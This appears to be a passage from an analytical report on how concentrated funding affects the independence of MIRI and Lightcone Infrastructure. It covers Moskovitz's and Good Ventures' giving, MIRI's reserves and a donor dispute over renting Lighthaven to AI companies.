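A reader could classify donors by how they describe themselves, by the institution that paid, or by what else they fund. The classification of Moskovitz, the most important case, depends on which criterion the reader uses.

Moskovitz's own descriptions of his place in effective altruism (EA) are mixed. In 2024 he wrote of finding "a different funder within the EA community" for some work, which suggests that he saw Good Ventures as one such funder. But he also wrote that he couldn't control the norms EA chose for itself, only "whether I fuel it". The New York Times calls him "deeply involved" in the movement, in an article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

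A count by institution includes grants from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds but excludes a personal gift from Moskovitz, even though that gift comes from the same fortune as Open Philanthropy's grants.

The donor's pattern of giving is the broadest criterion. It would include Tallinn, who has put large sums into reducing AI risk, and perhaps Buterin. But it becomes circular if a gift to MIRI counts as evidence, because every MIRI donor would then qualify. A reader therefore has to look at the donor's other gifts, which is impossible when the donor is anonymous.

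Habryka and Moskovitz disagree about how far EA's influence on donors extends. Habryka argued that unusual research of the kind Open Philanthropy had supported played a major role in attracting Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that the three donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy.

The table applies progressively broader definitions to the $71.3M that MIRI received from 2016 to early 2026.

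| Donors counted as EA | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds | $16.6M | 23% |
| Also Moskovitz's 2026 gift | $26.6M | 37% |
| Also Tallinn and SFF | $30.5M | 43% |
| Also Buterin | $35.6M | 50% |
| Also the anonymous investor of 2021 | $52.7M | 74% |

The amount for Tallinn and SFF is a minimum, and the last row is only a test of how much the unknown donor could matter.

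The EA share of Lightcone's known 2026 money varies just as widely with the definition. It is zero if only EA institutions count, since both large awards came through SFF. It rises to 59% if Moskovitz counts as an EA donor, and to 72% if Tallinn does too. Calling either organisation "EA-funded" therefore means little without a definition.

### Why Good Ventures withdrew from Lightcone's field

Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

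Moskovitz's explanation was mainly about responsibility. Each area of funding took some of his energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He also felt responsible for what grantees did. He no longer wanted to learn that someone he loathed had been given a public stage and that he had "paid for the platform". He didn't name the person or the event.

In 2019 the couple's philanthropy made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but he wrote that many people in the city still blamed the couple.

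Moskovitz first tried to be more selective within each area. But he couldn't tell from his first impression of a grant whether he would later regret it, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He decided he would rather miss some valuable grants than keep trying to select within areas. He particularly objected to "decoupling", the rationalist habit of judging someone's ideas on one subject separately from their views on others. He thought it made room for people with fringe opinions.

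Habryka called the new policy a blacklist. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, and Habryka wanted Open Philanthropy to judge it by its effect on AI risk. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which Habryka says that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Moskovitz at first agreed that reputation was part of the reason, but later complained that readers were reducing everything he said to public relations.

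Moskovitz and Habryka disagree more about the motive than about what happened. When accused of blacklisting, Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes", and Habryka thanked him for being clear. Neither said that Good Ventures had found LessWrong ineffective. An organisation can therefore lose a major funder over its associations even if the funder thinks its work is valuable.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding some areas it had avoided, including research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. The announcement didn't mention Lightcone, and late that year Habryka still believed that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could not recommend grants to Lightcone.

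Open Philanthropy had affected Lightcone's decisions before it stopped funding it. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF's grantmaking system and on Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would bring in more funders. He stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy then declined to pay for anything except LessWrong. He conceded that it wasn't unreasonable to expect Tallinn to pay for those projects instead.

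This is the clearest public example of a donor changing what either organisation did. Open Philanthropy could decline to pay, so it didn't need to give an order. Funders can also affect groups that are trying to guess what the funders want. Habryka reported that Moskovitz's decisions had made other people more cautious. Moskovitz accepted this and said he hadn't intended it.

### How independent Lightcone was afterwards

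By late 2025 Lightcone was getting most of its funding from private individuals, and it expected to close if it raised less than $1.4M. Its survival could show that it was independent of Good Ventures, or only that it found replacement funding in time.

There is good evidence that Lightcone didn't change its views to win the money back. Habryka told Moskovitz in public that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He also defended giving a platform to people he found despicable, because he thought a discussion site should let its users form their own opinions. Lightcone has since returned to building tools for funders. It runs Lightcone Commons, which lets several donors share the cost of a grant and rely on outside evaluators.

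However, it's easier to criticise a funder who has already left, so criticising a current one would be stronger evidence of independence. Habryka could provide that evidence by continuing to criticise Moskovitz's grantmaking, since Moskovitz is expected to provide 59% of Lightcone's known 2026 funding. If Habryka stopped, the new money would be one possible reason, though he might also have changed his mind.

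The argument that Lightcone was merely rescued is based on how close it came to closing. Two large gifts helped it through 2023, and in mid-2025 it needed new money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund to pay the interest that Tallinn's company had let it defer. Its backup plan was a loan against the property next door, worth about $1M.

Raising exactly $1.4M for 2026 would have kept Lightcone open but forced it to mortgage that property. Habryka estimated that the mortgage would cost $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income.

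By March 2026 Lightcone had raised $1.40M on Every.org, or about $1.58M if SFF's match applied to all of it. Without one $160,000 gift, the total would have been at the threshold for closing, unless enough money had arrived by other routes. A donor who gave only 11% of the Every.org total could therefore have decided whether Lightcone survived. When an organisation has almost no savings, the largest donor's share of donations can understate that donor's importance.

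"Private individuals" also doesn't mean small donors. Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb are all private individuals, and so is Moskovitz.

Lightcone seems to have kept control of its views but not of its size. Its budget fell by more than half, and it gave up projects that nobody would fund. It became independent of Good Ventures by relying on other wealthy donors who worry about AI.

### MIRI's reserves

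Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other funders, and not from "structural control". Similarly, a donor has less power over a charity that could pay its costs in another way, and savings are one such way. If a charity has reserves R, spends S a year and receives O a year from its other donors, it can continue without its largest donor for

R / (S − O) years

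as long as S is larger than O.

MIRI expected to have $16M in reserves at the end of 2024 and to spend $6.5M to $7M in 2025, so it could have continued for more than two years without donations. Donations covered 9% of its costs in 2024, so no donor that year could have forced a quick change by withholding a gift.

This freedom had practical effects. MIRI could begin its move to communications and policy in 2023 without first persuading its old funders.

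But the reserves only delayed the need for donors' approval. MIRI warned in 2024 that it would have to change its plans drastically if its new work proved harder to fund. It also relied less on donors but more on financial markets, since most of its reserves were in stocks and bonds. If $12M was invested, a 20% fall in markets would have cost MIRI $2.4M, about four times its 2024 donations.

By late 2025 MIRI's reserves were heading for $10M and money was affecting its plans again. Partly because of funding, MIRI was unsure whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more (MIRI, 2025). About two-thirds of its projected 2026 budget was for staff, a cost that is hard to cut quickly.

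MIRI says the gifts around the fundraiser then "roughly tripled" its reserves, though $26.3M is about 2.6 times the expected $10M. Moskovitz can't take back an unconditional gift, so his $10M makes MIRI less dependent on future donations, including his own, as long as MIRI doesn't expand much.

If MIRI grows, the gift could have the opposite effect. The table shows how soon MIRI would fall below its target of two years' spending if it started with $26.3M and had no new donations or investment gains.

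| Yearly spending | Two-year target | Money above the target | Time until it reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8M | $16M | $10.3M | 15 months |
| $10M | $20M | $6.3M | 8 months |

If MIRI spent $10M a year, it would need more new money, and sooner. The 350 donors in its last fundraiser gave $1.8M, so it would probably have to ask Moskovitz or someone equally rich. Moskovitz could then have more influence over MIRI than when he made the gift, even if he attached no conditions to it.

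MIRI's announcement doesn't mention any conditions. If Moskovitz limited what MIRI can spend the money on or when, the audited accounts for 2026 should show a restricted balance, as earlier accounts did for the anonymous investor's gift. An informal understanding wouldn't appear there. No statement by Moskovitz about why he funded MIRI had turned up by early December 2026.

In a November 2026 statement, included in the article that Jacobine quotes, Moskovitz says that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. MIRI goes further and wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It published a book arguing for this before he gave the $10M, so the gift can't explain its position. Donors usually choose organisations they already agree with, so agreement between a donor and an organisation is weak evidence of influence.

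Moskovitz funded MIRI even though he also had an investment that might have discouraged him. He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and the policy that MIRI wants would probably reduce the value of their stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars. They moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

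### Research on revenue concentration

Research on other nonprofits is only partly relevant. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that American nonprofits had steadier revenue when they relied more equally on donations, earned income and investments. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found a small positive relationship between diversification and financial health. However, *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that concentrated revenue was associated with faster growth in financial capacity.

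This research mostly compares types of revenue rather than individual donors. By that measure, MIRI looks highly concentrated in 2021, when almost all its revenue was donations, and well diversified in 2024, when donations were well under half. But the gifts it received in 2021 gave it years of freedom, and by 2024 it was running down its savings. Financial health is also different from independence, since a charity could have very steady revenue because it always does what its funders want.

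### Small donors and accountability

A charity with many small donors can offend any one of them without risking much of its funding. This protects it from pressure, but it also leaves a donor with a legitimate complaint little power. A dispute over who can rent Lighthaven shows both effects.

Mikhail Samin, who had donated to Lightcone, objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Samin (2025) also wrote in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that Habryka said Lightcone would let AI companies use the venue, perhaps at a higher price, to recruit staff to make AI more capable. Samin reported that some friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they had thought they were supporting a place that helped humanity survive. Lighthaven's website describes its purpose in similar terms.

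Habryka replied that the claim about AI companies was "technically true" but left out how high the price might be. He suggested at least three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, which could fund a large part of Lightcone's operations for months. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would lose more than it gained. He also said that many of Samin's other claims were false, including some about a separate dispute over confidential information.

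Habryka's argument is reasonable if Lightcone charges that much and spends the profit well. Donors can't easily check either condition, because Lightcone doesn't publish what each client pays. Someone who opposes helping AI companies at any price would still object. Renting to them would also replace some of Lightcone's dependence on donors with dependence on companies that its users often criticise.

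Samin's post had a score of −60 on LessWrong when Habryka's reply had 56. Commenters criticised the post's tone and its account of the confidentiality dispute, so the scores don't show that most donors approved of the rental policy. Small donors could at least find the criticism before they gave, because the post stayed on LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, and Lightcone included Samin's recommendation against donating in its next fundraising appeal.

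A year earlier, Moskovitz had similarly objected to paying for a platform for people he loathed. Lightcone kept its open approach despite both complaints. Moskovitz's objection contributed to the loss of a funder that had supplied at least a third of Lightcone's donations in 2023, while Samin's had no visible effect on its finances. A large donor can do real financial harm to an organisation that ignores their complaint, whether or not the complaint is fair.

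Small donors gain similar power only if many of them act together, and then they may no longer be independent of one another. Habryka expected Anthropic's employees to give away billions of dollars a year if the company went public, which it did in November 2026. If 200 of them each gave Lightcone the same amount, the largest donor's share would be 0.5%. But all 200 would have an interest in Anthropic, one of the companies that people argue about on LessWrong.
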